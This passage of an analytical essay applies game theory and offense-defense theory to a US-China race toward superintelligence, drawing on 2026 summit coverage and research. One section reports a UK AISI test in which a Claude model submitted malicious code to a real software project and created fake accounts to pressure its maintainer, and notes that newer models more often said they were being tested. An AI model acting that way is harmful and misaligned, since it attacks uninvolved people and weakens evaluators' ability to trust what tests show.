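Acharya and Ramsay find that talk helps much less. In the version of their model described above, talk makes no difference when only one country can speak, even if it can choose from any finite number of messages. If both can speak but each has only two possible messages, talk still fails when the trust threshold is above 87.5%. It may also fail at lower thresholds, but they haven't proved that. Their results are compatible with Baliga and Sjöström's because the two models involve different kinds of uncertainty. Baliga and Sjöström's governments differ in what they want,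 so some gain by sending a message that others avoid. In Acharya and Ramsay's model, the countries are unsure about a fact that affects them both, and a country with a slightly less favorable reading of that fact wants to send the same reassuring message as one with a better reading.

Rivals in AI probably have both kinds of doubt. Leaders' meetings might help a government judge whether its rival wants dominance, but assurances alone would do less to settle how dangerous AI is. Talk is useless in a prisoner's dilemma. Baliga and Sjöström say their results on communication don't apply to starting a war when the advantage of striking first seems large. A government that expected a decisive advantage from building superintelligence first would be in a similar position.

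### Taking a small risk first

A state can also show its intentions by doing something that a hostile state would be unwilling to do. *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (Kydd, 2000) and Kydd's 2005 book, *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations*, show that such signals can reassure if trustworthy states are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation.

In Kydd's model, two states meet twice, and the stakes can be lower or higher in the first meeting than in the second. Benign states have stag hunt preferences, and hostile states have prisoner's dilemma preferences. If the first stakes are very low, hostile states cooperate too, so that they can exploit a trusting rival later. If the first stakes are very high, even benign states are afraid to cooperate. In between, only benign states cooperate, so each side learns whether the other is benign or hostile.

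This middle range narrows as states become more distrustful. In a simple example, a benign state gets 3 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for a mutual race and 0 for holding back alone. A hostile state's payoffs are the same, except that it gets 3 for racing alone and 2 for mutual restraint. If each state thinks there is a one-in-three chance that the other is benign, the signal works when the first stakes are between about 67% and 200% of the second. If the chance is 10%, they must be between 20% and 25%, and if it is 1%, between 2% and about 2.04%. So Kydd is right that even very distrustful states can find a suitable first step, but they would have to judge its size very precisely.

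*Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes 2020) tested the model with these payoffs on 321 participants, almost all of them undergraduates. A computer randomly made each player benign or hostile, and the players knew the odds. As Kydd predicted, cooperation in the first round was a better sign of a benign partner when more was at stake. Benign players made fewer than 60% of the choices to cooperate in that round at the lowest stakes and nearly 85% at the highest. Pairs of benign players were most likely to cooperate in the second round when the first round's stakes had been intermediate.

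But they cooperated much less than the model predicts. Even when players knew that two-thirds of the others were benign, pairs of benign players both held back at most 54% of the time. When only one-third were benign, 60 to 80% of such pairs failed to cooperate at stakes where the model predicts that reassurance should at least partly work. Many players were too pessimistic, and it cost them money. In one condition, cooperating in the first round earned an average of $0.91 over the game, while defecting earned $0.65. The players who wrongly defected were also worse at judging others, guessing their partner's type correctly 65% of the time, compared with 79% for those who cooperated.

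### Was the nuclear arms race a stag hunt?

Game theorists commonly modeled the arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union as a prisoner's dilemma. Plous (1985), in *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities*, challenged this with survey data from the US Senate and from people standing in for the Soviet elite, along with a review of both sides' public declarations. Plous concluded that the race looked more like a "perceptual dilemma", in which each side's first choice was for both to disarm, but each believed the other's first choice was to arm alone. In the terms used here, each side had the preferences of a stag hunt but thought its rival had those of a prisoner's dilemma.

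It matters for policy which of these is right. In a later experiment, reported in a second article titled *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities* (Plous, 1987), disarmament initiatives produced significantly more cooperation from people in a perceptual dilemma than from those in a prisoner's dilemma. Continuing with the status quo kept both groups competing.

The survey is weak evidence about what the two governments wanted. Senators have good reasons to say they prefer mutual disarmament even if they don't, and nobody asked the Soviet leaders themselves. Kydd's 2005 book describes a different game, in which the United States mainly wanted security and the Soviet Union was probably expansionist, so American mistrust was largely justified. In Kydd's account, the Cold War ended when Mikhail Gorbachev made concessions that an expansionist leader would not have made, which convinced even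 suspicious Americans that Soviet aims had changed.

In *Psychology and Security*, Jervis says he has given different answers over the years to the question of whether the Cold War was a security dilemma. One answer was that the Cold War had elements of a deep security dilemma but came mainly from a clash between two social systems, which left little room for mutual security until Soviet policy changed. If scholars still disagree about this rivalry decades after it ended, they are unlikely to settle which game the AI race resembles by watching two governments compete.

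### From students to governments

The direction of the laboratory results probably carries over to governments better than the size. People hold back less often when they have more to lose by doing so alone, and it would be surprising if governments were different. The exact percentages are less likely to carry over. In the experiment by Dal Bó and colleagues, a student could lose at most $17.50 by holding back alone instead of racing, the payoffs were fixed and known, and the choices had no labels like "race" or "disarm". Yoder and Haynes suggest that experienced policymakers might follow the rational model more closely than students do, but they don't assume this. Governments also have intelligence agencies and diplomats, which could calm their fears or increase them.

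The biggest difference is repetition. A student who held back alone lost some points and then played again with someone else, but a state that holds back while its rival builds a decisive AI system may never get another chance. The first-round results are a better guide to that choice than the later ones, because the students had not yet learned from experience. They paid less attention to the payoffs in that round. Even with a trust threshold of 91%, 40% held back, and with a threshold of 24%, 16% raced. This suggests that a single irreversible choice would be harder to predict than a long rivalry, and that a low threshold would give less protection.

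Signals are also less useful when a loss can't be reversed. In Kydd's model, a benign state that guesses wrong loses only the small first stake and can defend itself in the second round. Two governments could similarly slow the training of new AI systems for a few months, provided that neither expected a few months to decide the race. Once either thinks the next system might be decisive, no first step is small enough to be safe, so they would need to test each other's intentions this way before then.

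## What if the two governments judge the risk differently?

Two governments can look at the same AI systems and reach very different estimates of the risk, and each will act on its own estimate. If their estimates differ this much, both will probably race, even if one would much rather not.

Jervis made a similar point about security in general. Leaders act on how vulnerable they feel, which may not match how vulnerable they are. That feeling depends on how much they will give up to be safer and how threatening they think other states are. Britain and France differed on both between the world wars, though they faced the same Germany. France kept the larger army and moved quickly against German assertiveness, which may have made hostility worse in the 1920s. Britain hoped for conciliation and so misjudged Hitler. After Hitler came to power, Britain and France each felt safer when the other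 rearmed, which shows that a state's reaction to another's weapons depends heavily on what it believes about that other state.

With AI, governments also have to estimate the chance that their own weapon will turn against them, which French generals never had to do with their tanks.

### One alarmed government is not enough

Take the earlier model in which nobody builds superintelligence if both states hold back. Let winning be worth 1, losing −1 and a catastrophe −9, so that racing alone is worse than mutual restraint once the risk passes 10%. Now suppose that a calm government puts the risk at 5% and an alarmed one puts it at 20%. Each works out its payoffs from its own estimate:

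| Outcome | Calm government (5%) | Alarmed government (20%) |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back (CC) | 0 | 0 |
| Races alone (DC) | 0.5 | −1 |
| Both race (DD) | −0.45 | −1.8 |
| Holds back alone (CD) | −1.4 | −2.6 |

The calm government does better by racing whatever its rival does. The alarmed government would hold back if it were at least 44% sure that its rival would too. But if it knows what the calm government believes, it knows that its rival will race, so it does better by racing too, with a payoff of −1.8 rather than −2.6. The only equilibrium is for both to race, even though the alarmed government believes there is a one-in-five chance of catastrophe.

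The calm government's estimate of the risk has to rise. If it rose to 15%, that government would hold back as long as it was at least 63% sure that its rival would too. Raising the alarmed government's estimate doesn't help. Even if that government put the risk at 90%, it would get −8.1 by racing and −8.2 by holding back alone, so it would still race if it expected the calm government to race.

Agreeing on the risk may not be enough either, because governments can disagree about how bad a catastrophe would be. If a government thought a catastrophe would be only three times as bad as winning would be good, it would race alone at any risk below 25%.

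The two governments can also disagree about who is ahead. Suppose the calm government thinks it would win a mutual race three times out of four. Its payoff from that race rises from −0.45 to about 0.03, slightly better than its payoff from mutual restraint, so the game becomes Deadlock from its point of view. Both governments could think they were the favorite. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that tests of its capabilities are imprecise, so rivals are likely to reach different conclusions about the balance of power.

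If the calm government thinks the race is even, it still prefers mutual restraint to a mutual race. It would therefore accept an agreement that neither side could break, but it would cheat on one it could break safely. The alarmed government could also offer a concession. Jervis notes that a state can encourage cooperation by increasing what its rival gains from mutual restraint, even if the rival keeps the whole benefit. In the example, a concession worth 1 to the calm government, given only while both sides held back, would lower its trust threshold to 66%.

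Problems at home can have a similar effect. Jervis argues that when a state has urgent domestic needs, spending on arms hurts it more and exploiting a rival benefits it less. ABC13 Houston's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that Americans in both parties worry about data centers' effects on farmland, water supplies and electricity bills. If such worries reduced the calm government's payoff from racing by 0.6, it would hold back if it were 78% sure that its rival would too, even though it still put the risk at 5%.

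In practice, neither government knows the other's estimate of the risk. Two alarmed governments would also race if each thought the other was probably calm. Plous believed the superpowers misread each other in a similar way during the Cold War. So it matters what governments tell each other about the risk and whether they have reason to believe it.

### What Washington and Beijing have said

On September 13, 2026, the day after Amodei called for slower progress, a reporter asked President Trump whether the industry should slow down or face regulation. According to ABC13 Houston, Trump replied that the United States was leading China and "I want to keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins." He accepted that guardrails were possible but complained of unnamed "negative forces" who warned of "things that won't happen". In the terms of the example, he put a high value on winning and a low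 probability on catastrophe, and each makes racing alone more attractive. He also said winning would help address the risks, and if he believes that, he has even less reason to fear racing alone.

Xi Jinping sounded more worried when he visited the White House on September 24. He said the two countries had a responsibility to "ensure the development of AI is always under human control", according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). Earlier, Trump had posted that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is", which the newspaper took to mean he still opposed guardrails.

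Xi's remark is weak evidence of how large he thinks the risk is. Every government wants to control its AI, whether it expects that to be easy or hard. China is also behind, so it would gain from American caution even if it thought the danger was small.

The summit did produce two written agreements, one to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with a meeting due in November, and one to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are nearly identical except that the American one refers to "Super Intelligence" and the Chinese one to "AI". Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to use the American term. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety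 channel* reports no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the summit's working groups might help keep disputes from escalating.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation and Xi again asked for human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). But Trump also said the two had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails". Catherine Thorbecke notes in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that he gave no details.

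The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks (*US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...*, 2026). According to Udinmwen, neither side has explained how the agreement would work (*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

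| Announcement | Where it comes from | Does it limit AI development? |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue on risks and benefits (September) | Written statements by both governments | No |
| Incident channel (September) | Written statements by both governments | No |
| "Joint guardrails" (November) | Trump's remarks | Not stated |
| Humans involved in military decisions (November) | Bessent's remarks | No |

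Neither government has publicly committed to developing AI more slowly. The military understanding, if it holds, covers how countries use AI, so a country could keep a person in every decision to fire and still race to build superintelligence. Meanwhile, the United States kept trying to slow China down. It tightened its restrictions on advanced chips just before the Shenzhen meeting, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

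### Is China racing to superintelligence?

Some researchers doubt that China is in this race. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, concludes that the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall and colleagues largely agree, writing in October 2026 that China was not obviously talking or acting, at least in public, as if it wanted to beat the United States to superintelligence. They also saw less secrecy and weaker controls on technology than in the nuclear arms race.

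Rendall and colleagues think some Americans who describe an AI race believe in it, while others may be exaggerating on purpose. Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which know more about AI than the officials they lobby and may profit from a policy of competition. Rendall and colleagues compare the companies to earlier groups that used inside knowledge to overstate foreign threats.

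There is some evidence on the other side. Roussel and colleagues report that the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that opposes a ban on superintelligence, pointed to Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, who announced a roadmap to superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion of investment. Alibaba's plans are not state policy. But Americans infer that their own country is racing largely from what its companies do, so it would be inconsistent to count OpenAI's ambitions and ignore Alibaba's.

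It is also hard to tell a country that is holding back from one that can't go faster. The Business Times reports that China has complained about American export controls on chips and other inputs constraining its companies, so at least some of its apparent restraint may be involuntary. If so, that restraint could end when China gets more chips. American policy is hard to read too. Rendall and colleagues see Washington's decision to allow conditional exports of Nvidia's H200 chips to China as a sign that the United States was not consistently racing either.

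Whether China is racing matters a great deal to an American government that is alarmed about the risk, and hardly at all to one that isn't. In the example, a government that put the risk at 20% would hold back if Ó hÉigeartaigh persuaded it that China was probably not racing. A government that put it at 5% would race anyway, and news that China was holding back would only make racing look more advantageous. Anyone who hopes to slow the United States by showing that China isn't racing therefore also needs to show that superintelligence is dangerous.

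China has to judge American intentions in the same way, and it has little reason to expect restraint from an administration that has announced a policy of "global AI dominance". Rendall and colleagues warn that if the American story takes hold, China might feel compelled to race, even if the story is false today.

### Evidence that could change a government's mind

An accident might persuade a calm government that the risk is higher than it thought. Suppose an incident is three times as likely if a race would end in a loss of control as if it wouldn't. By Bayes' rule, the calm government should then raise its estimate from 5% to about 14%, and the alarmed government from 20% to about 43%. The estimates are further apart than before, but both are now above 10%, so the governments are in a stag hunt.

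Reassuring evidence of the same strength would lower the estimates to about 2% and 8%. The governments would then be closer to agreement, but both would want to race alone. Bringing their estimates together helps restraint only if both end up high enough.

One candidate for such an incident occurred in July 2026, during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute said that no harm resulted. It later replayed the scenario and published a fuller analysis in October, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). Telling the model that its target was a real person unconnected to the test did not make it attack less often, although it often said, when asked separately, that such an attack would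 be harmful.

A worried official could take this as evidence that a model can recognize harm and cause it anyway. Rendall and colleagues cite the institute's original incident report as evidence that AI systems already break rules knowingly. A less worried official could reply that the testers had left internet access on and turned off the safeguards against cyberattacks, as Anthropic explains in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Newer Claude models also attacked less often in the replays, but they more often said that they were being tested, so it isn't clear how much their behavior really improved. Two governments could study the same evidence and still disagree about how much it should change their estimates of the risk.

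The country where an incident happens also matters. A Chinese official who reads about an American model misbehaving in a British test may conclude that Western developers are careless and that Chinese developers would do better. An incident in a Chinese laboratory would probably do more to persuade officials in Beijing that the risk is real. The two governments could use the new channel to report incidents to each other, but Berkowitz notes that it is unclear which incidents would justify using it or what each side would tell the other.

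Surveys of experts are less dramatic and probably less persuasive. Roussel and colleagues chose their 15% risk using a survey in which AI researchers were split fairly evenly over whether the chance of a very bad outcome was at least 10%. In the example, 10% is also the risk at which the game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt, so either government could find plenty of experts who agreed with it.

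Roussel and colleagues nevertheless think that governments' estimates of the risk are rising. They cite open letters from researchers, President Biden's executive order on AI safety, and the Bletchley Declaration, all from 2023. In the declaration, 28 countries, including the United States and China, raised concerns about catastrophic risks. By May 2024, ten countries and the European Union had agreed to form a network of AI safety institutes. However, most of this evidence comes from the United States and its allies, and an election can quickly lower a government's estimate. Rendall and colleagues report that in early 2025 the Trump administration's cuts meant dismissing most of the federal employees who worked on AI, including on its safety.

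A long period without accidents could also lower a government's estimate of the risk. Rendall and colleagues expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction for now, and fear that apparent success in controlling AGI would make them complacent. They think states have already become complacent about nuclear weapons, because those that have avoided nuclear war so far behave as though deterrence will always work.

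### Why warnings are easy to dismiss

Warnings about the risk have the same weakness as promises of restraint, because a government can gain from them even when they are insincere. In the example, a calm government that races gets 0.5 if its rival holds back and −0.45 if its rival also races, so it too has a reason to sound alarmed if that would persuade its rival to hold back.

Such suspicion is already common. The Chinese experts in the Global Times saw American calls for a slowdown as an attempt to contain China, and Americans could as easily say that Xi talks about human control because China is behind. A government that thinks the danger is small is especially likely to suspect a trick, because it needs another explanation for the warnings.

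People inside the United States distrust each other's warnings too. ABC13 Houston reports that David Sacks, who co-chairs a White House advisory council on science and technology, answered the executives by saying that they set the pace themselves and could simply agree not to build superintelligence. His challenge is fair, but executives who keep building may still believe their own warnings. The alarmed government in the example believes its warning and races anyway because it expects its rival to continue, and a company could be in the same position.

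Warnings are more convincing when the people who give them lose something by doing so. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic over concerns about AI and now urges the United States and China to slow down together, hoping people in China working on the same technology will reach the same conclusion. A resignation is better evidence of sincerity than a press release from a company that keeps selling its models, though a sincere person can still be wrong about the risk. The British institute's report is also more convincing because the institute was describing a failure in its own test.

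Governments could also share what they learn about keeping AI under control. Rendall and colleagues recall that during the Cold War the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, which make it harder to use a nuclear weapon without authorization. They think sharing alignment research would signal a wish to cooperate. It might, but even a government that meant to race would want its rival's AI to be safe, so sharing is better evidence that a government takes the danger seriously than that it will hold back.

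Beliefs about a rival can change a great deal over time. Jervis reports that by the 1970s, 36% of American military officers thought the Soviet Union's motives were mainly defensive. Less than twenty years earlier, officers had disagreed only about whether it wanted to conquer the world or merely to expand. Governments that expect superintelligence within a few years may not have that long.

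## Does advanced AI favor attack or defense?

AI probably helps attackers in some fields and defenders in others. The best evidence is about hacking, where AI seems to favor attackers for now but could favor defenders later. In biology, there are good reasons to expect attackers to gain more, but there is less evidence. Even a country with superintelligence would probably find trying to conquer a nuclear-armed rival too dangerous, although that claim rests almost entirely on argument rather than evidence.

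In the RAND model and similar models, the value of coming first is an assumption. In practice, that value depends largely on what the winner could do to the loser, and therefore on how hard the loser would be to attack.

### Two tests and four worlds

Jervis says that offense has the advantage when it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its territory than to defend one's own. He splits this offense-defense balance into two questions. The first is whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar on defense to offset each dollar its rival spends on forces that could attack it. The second is whether it is better to strike first or to wait and absorb an attack, given the forces both sides already have.

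The relative cost of attack and defense matters most for arms races. Suppose a dollar of defense offsets two dollars of attacking forces, and that a state could also attack with whatever it buys to defend itself. If one state spends $100 million on new arms, its rival can restore its safety with $50 million. The first state then needs $25 million to respond, and so on, until the race stops at a combined total of about $200 million. If it instead takes two dollars of defense to offset one dollar of attacking forces, the responses grow to $200 million, $400 million and $800 million, and the race has no natural end.

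The reward for striking first matters most in a crisis. Before the First World War, the European armies believed that whoever moved first could disrupt the other side's mobilization and gain a permanent lead. The navies saw no such advantage in moving first, because they knew that submarines, mines and coastal forts would protect a fleet in port, so each prepared to defend itself. The armies were wrong, because trenches and machine guns gave the defense an overwhelming advantage. Jervis thinks that if governments had known this, they would have rushed for their own trenches instead of the enemy's territory.

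He then combines the balance with distinguishability, meaning whether a rival can tell defensive forces from offensive ones:

| | Offense has the advantage | Defense has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Rivals cannot tell the forces apart** | Doubly dangerous | A security dilemma, but states may be able to be safe at the same time |
| **Rivals can tell the forces apart** | No security dilemma, but aggression is possible and states get some warning | Doubly stable |

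Jervis places Europe before 1914 close to the doubly dangerous world because of what its leaders believed, although their technology would have allowed the doubly stable one. Most of history falls in the top right, since fortifications help the defender but the armies and guns behind them can also advance. For the bottom left, he has to imagine that both superpowers rely on missile submarines and have become very good at hunting them. The offense-defense balance determines only AI's column in the table, while its row depends on whether a rival can recognize defensive AI.

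### How an offensive advantage changes the game

An offensive advantage raises the payoff for racing alone (DC), because the racer can do more with its lead, and lowers the payoff for holding back alone (CD), because the racer can do more to the state that held back. If a lone racer in the stag hunt with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1 takes an extra amount *k* from the other state, temptation and exposure both rise by *k*. A negative *k* represents a defensive advantage.

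| *k* | DC | CD | Temptation | Exposure | Trust threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 | 2 | −2 | 0 | 0% |
| −0.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 | −1.5 | 0.5 | 25% |
| 0 | 3 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 3.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 | 75% |
| 0.9 | 3.9 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 1.9 | 95% |
| 1.5 | 4.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 | none (prisoner's dilemma) |

Better defenses reduce both reasons to race, whereas a larger shared loss from losing control of AI leaves exposure unchanged in the RAND model.

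When offense has the advantage, even a state that wants only safety can have the preferences of a prisoner's dilemma. Glaser (1997), in *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, explains that such a state may see expansion as useful if it faces a greedy rival, because expanding would make it safer. A government in this position might build superintelligence while its rival held back, to disarm the rival before the rival changed its mind. Glaser notes that some game theorist colleagues objected that a state's payoffs shouldn't depend on the kind of adversary it faces, and he agrees that a better version of the argument would need a game with several periods.

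A larger offensive advantage can sometimes leave states better off overall. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how much to arm and whether to attack, and finds that they do worst when the offensive advantage is intermediate. At that level, they have to arm heavily to deter each other, and the wars they do fight are large. With a very strong offensive advantage, war is likely but tends to be smaller, quicker and cheaper, though that would do little to reassure a government that expected to lose.

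### Can anyone measure the balance?

The 1973 Arab-Israeli war shows that the balance between attack and defense can be hard to judge even after a war. The first analyses suggested that cheap new missiles had given defense the advantage again, which would have let a peaceful state buy $20,000 missiles instead of $500,000 tanks. Further study cast doubt on this, and Jervis, writing five years after the war, could not reach a firm judgment.

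Critics also question offense-defense theory itself. *Does Offense-Defense Theory Have a Future?* (Lynn-Jones, 2001) lists their standard objections, including that nobody can sort weapons into offensive and defensive ones and that states misjudge the balance. Jack Levy criticized the early definitions of the balance in 1984. Stephen Van Evera later defined it to include doctrine, geography, domestic politics and diplomacy as well as technology. Critics replied that this made the theory's main prediction circular, because it then says that war is more likely when conquest is easy, and that conquest is easy when everything that matters favors it.

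In *Rebuilding the foundations of offense-defense theory*, Biddle (2001) argues that the balance depends mainly on the strategies and tactics that armies choose, and that a theory built on those choices outperforms one built on technology. In *Grasping the Technological Peace*, Lieber (2000) examines railroads, the revolution in artillery and small arms, the tank and nuclear weapons. Lieber accepts that a technology can occasionally favor one side, but concludes that leaders' beliefs about the balance had little effect on the likelihood of war. This counts against Jervis's account of 1914, which relies on mistaken beliefs about the balance.

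The historical record doesn't settle the question either. Van Evera found that the data clearly confirmed the theory and would have to be very different to refute it. But *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648*, a paper the political scientist James Fearon first presented in 1995, calls the support from European wars "decidedly mixed". One reason Fearon doubts the theory is that an attacker's advantage on land may make the outcome of a war less predictable, which could deter cautious leaders from starting one.

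In *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, Glaser and Kaufmann (1998) reply that critics exaggerate how hard the balance is to measure. They define it as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. An analyst could at least estimate this ratio for two particular countries. Lynn-Jones finds many of the standard criticisms unpersuasive, but thinks scholars should stop looking for a single balance and accept that there are several, at different levels and for different purposes.

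This last suggestion suits AI, which can write a phishing email, fly a drone or design a protein. Like electricity, AI has too many applications for an overall verdict on whether it favors attack to be much help. Biddle's objection still applies within each field, because much depends on who gets a capability first and how quickly they put it to use.

### Hacking

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, ask how the balance changes when both sides invest more. If $3 million of attacking forces can just beat $1 million of defenses, it often doesn't follow that $6 million can beat $2 million, though people tend to assume so. For example, a wall along half a border is nearly useless because the attacker can walk around it, but doubling its length may stop an invasion.

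Their simplest model of this is about zero days, which are software flaws that an attacker knows about and the people responsible for the software do not. The attack that the United States and Israel made on Iran's nuclear facility at Natanz used four of them. Suppose a system has *N* flaws, and that the attacker finds *A* of them and the defender *D*, at random. The defender fixes what it finds. The attacker can then expect to be left with

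***A* × (*N* − *D*) ÷ *N***

flaws that still work. The second column of this table gives the result when there are 10 flaws and both sides make the same effort. The third changes one assumption and supposes that defenders fix only half of the flaws they find.

| Flaws each side finds | Usable flaws if defenders fix all they find | Usable flaws if they fix half |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
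| 5 | 2.5 | 3.75 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 4.8 |
| 10 | 0 | 5 |

In the original model, more effort on both sides helps the attacker at first, because the two sides are unlikely to find the same flaws. Later it helps the defender, because few flaws remain that the defender hasn't found. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this offensive-then-defensive scaling, and they find the same pattern in a model of a ground invasion. Suppose there are ten points to defend and the attacker needs twice the defender's strength to break through. If each side has one unit of force, 0.8 units of the attacking force get through. If each has two, 1.2 units get through, and if each has five, none do.

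The third column shows how much depends on repairs. When defenders fix only half of the flaws they find, extra effort helps the attacker at every level. It eventually favors defense only if they fix more than half. AI most obviously speeds up finding flaws, but repairs also require someone to test the fix and millions of users to install it, and some equipment never gets updated.

Garfinkel and Dafoe's model also assumes that no new flaws appear. In an article for War on the Rocks, they write that the defender will "eventually discover every vulnerability that can be discovered". In their longer paper, they claim only that automated tools would decisively favor defense if the tools found most flaws faster than programmers introduced new ones. AI now writes a great deal of software, so it introduces flaws as well as finding them. Defenders also benefit if both sides use similar AI tools, because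 the two sides will tend to find the same flaws, which the defender can then fix.

In 2019 human experts could still consistently find software flaws that automated tools missed. By April 2026 Anthropic was restricting access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of its hacking ability, and offering it to selected organizations to secure their software. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, but it was unclear how much better the model was at finding them in practice.

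This difference probably favors attackers in the short run. A defender who knows about a flaw can usually fix it without building a working attack, but an attacker has to build one. Faster exploitation also makes known flaws more dangerous, because an attacker who can turn a published flaw into a working attack within hours will reach many users before they install the fix.

Defenders with early access to new models have limited time to prepare before attackers get similar ones. Epoch AI estimated in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) that models anyone can download trail the best ones by about half a year in cybersecurity. If organizations use that time to fix most of the flaws the new models can find, they may reach the part of the curve where AI favors defense. Otherwise, attackers will have tools that can find the many flaws that remain.

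An advantage in hacking also falls far short of Jervis's definition of offensive advantage, which is about destroying armies and taking territory. A state that can break into its rival's power grid can do a lot of harm, but it still has to deal with the rival's army and nuclear weapons.

### Nuclear forces

Jervis treats nuclear deterrence as equivalent to an advantage for the defense. Nobody can reliably defend a city against a large nuclear attack, but attacking makes no sense because the attacker will be destroyed in return. Security was also cheap, since in 1978 the United States spent less than 1% of its national product on deterring a direct attack. Both superpowers could be secure at the same time, neither had to match every weapon the other built, and neither gained by striking first.

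All of this depends on a second-strike capability, meaning that enough weapons would survive a surprise attack to destroy the attacker in return. Rendall and colleagues report worries that AI might locate a rival's submarines and mobile missile launchers, so that a first strike could destroy them, and that it might make a leak-proof missile defense possible. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* says superintelligence might produce a "wonder weapon" able to overcome cyber defenses and disable an enemy's command systems. It cites another report, which says the only country with superintelligence might be "as overwhelming as the Conquistadors to the Aztecs".

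Fearon argues in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection that RAND published, that AGI is unlikely to help a country take much territory from a nuclear-armed state. He uses "AGI" to include superintelligence. Even without AGI of its own, a nuclear-armed state can destroy some of the attacker's cities, which makes it dangerous to invade, even for an army with swarms of AI-controlled drones.

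Fearon argues that if AI could hack into a country's nuclear command system, the country could cut that system off from outside networks. He doubts that physics and engineering allow perfect missile defense, but if AI achieved it, the other side could smuggle small nuclear devices into the attacker's country ahead of time, much as traffickers bring in drugs. He concedes that he has no answer if AI could brainwash or extort a country's leaders, though he isn't sure that nuclear weapons would then be among the country's five biggest problems.

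Some arithmetic supports him. Suppose an attacker faces 100 warheads and its defenses have a 95% chance of stopping each one. On average, five get through, and the chance of stopping all 100 is less than 1%. To have even a 50% chance of stopping them all, the defenses would need a 99.3% chance of stopping each warhead. Similarly, if a country had ten submarines at sea and the attacker had a 90% chance of destroying each, there would be a 65% chance that at least one survived.

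However, these calculations assume that the fate of each warhead or submarine is independent of the others. A discovery that made the oceans transparent would expose every submarine at once. The two approaches also work much better together. If a surprise attack destroyed 95 of the 100 warheads, defenses with a 95% chance of stopping each remaining warhead would have a 77% chance of stopping all five. That leaves a 23% chance of losing at least one city, which few governments would accept in peacetime. In a crisis, a government that expected to be attacked anyway might compare that risk with facing all 100 warheads, and then Jervis's second test would favor striking first.

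Fearon's countermeasures also take time, and the threatened country has to know it needs them. He expects states to restore their deterrents if AI weakens them, and accepts that the resulting arms race would be costly and could itself be dangerous. In another chapter of the collection, Miles Brundage points out that the superpowers took years to develop the ideas and diplomacy that made deterrence fairly stable, while AI could change the strategic situation within weeks or months. Hiding bombs in foreign cities would be a particularly unstable way to restore deterrence, because a bomb that went off by accident or that the host country discovered could start the war it was meant to prevent.

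No one has publicly shown that AI can track a whole submarine fleet or stop a large missile attack, and no public test could rule it out. Fearon's argument is the stronger of the two because an attacker has to succeed almost completely and in secret, while the defender needs only a few weapons to survive by any route. He also reasonably objects that if analysts may credit AI with any power the laws of physics permit, no policy can protect against it. Racing to get such powers first would also make little sense, he argues, because no one could trust even their own government with them.

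A mistaken belief that deterrence is failing can still do damage. Rendall and colleagues warn that unjustified fear of a first strike might make states quick to attack. Lieber found that such beliefs have rarely caused wars, which is somewhat reassuring, but three of his four cases predate nuclear weapons.

LawAI concludes that the value of winning the race depends more on nuclear deterrence than on AGI. If AGI leaves deterrence intact, the winner won't rule the world, and if it undermines deterrence, it threatens international security whoever wins.

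### Biology

An attacker needs a new pathogen to work once, while defenders have to detect it, develop a vaccine or treatment, mass-produce it and get it to people who are already falling ill. AI could shorten the design work on both sides, but trials, manufacturing and distribution would still slow the defense. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's terms, defenders are also far from the point where they could cover everything, because the number of possible pathogens is enormous. They would do better with measures that work against many pathogens at once, such as cleaner indoor air.

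Fearon plays down the danger of conquest, but he expects the most worrying effects of AGI on national security to come from individuals and small groups gaining access to weapons of mass destruction. He also thinks the risk of laboratory accidents would grow. Brundage argues that a model need only be "good enough" to design a pathogen, and that such a model will probably become widely available before effective safeguards do.

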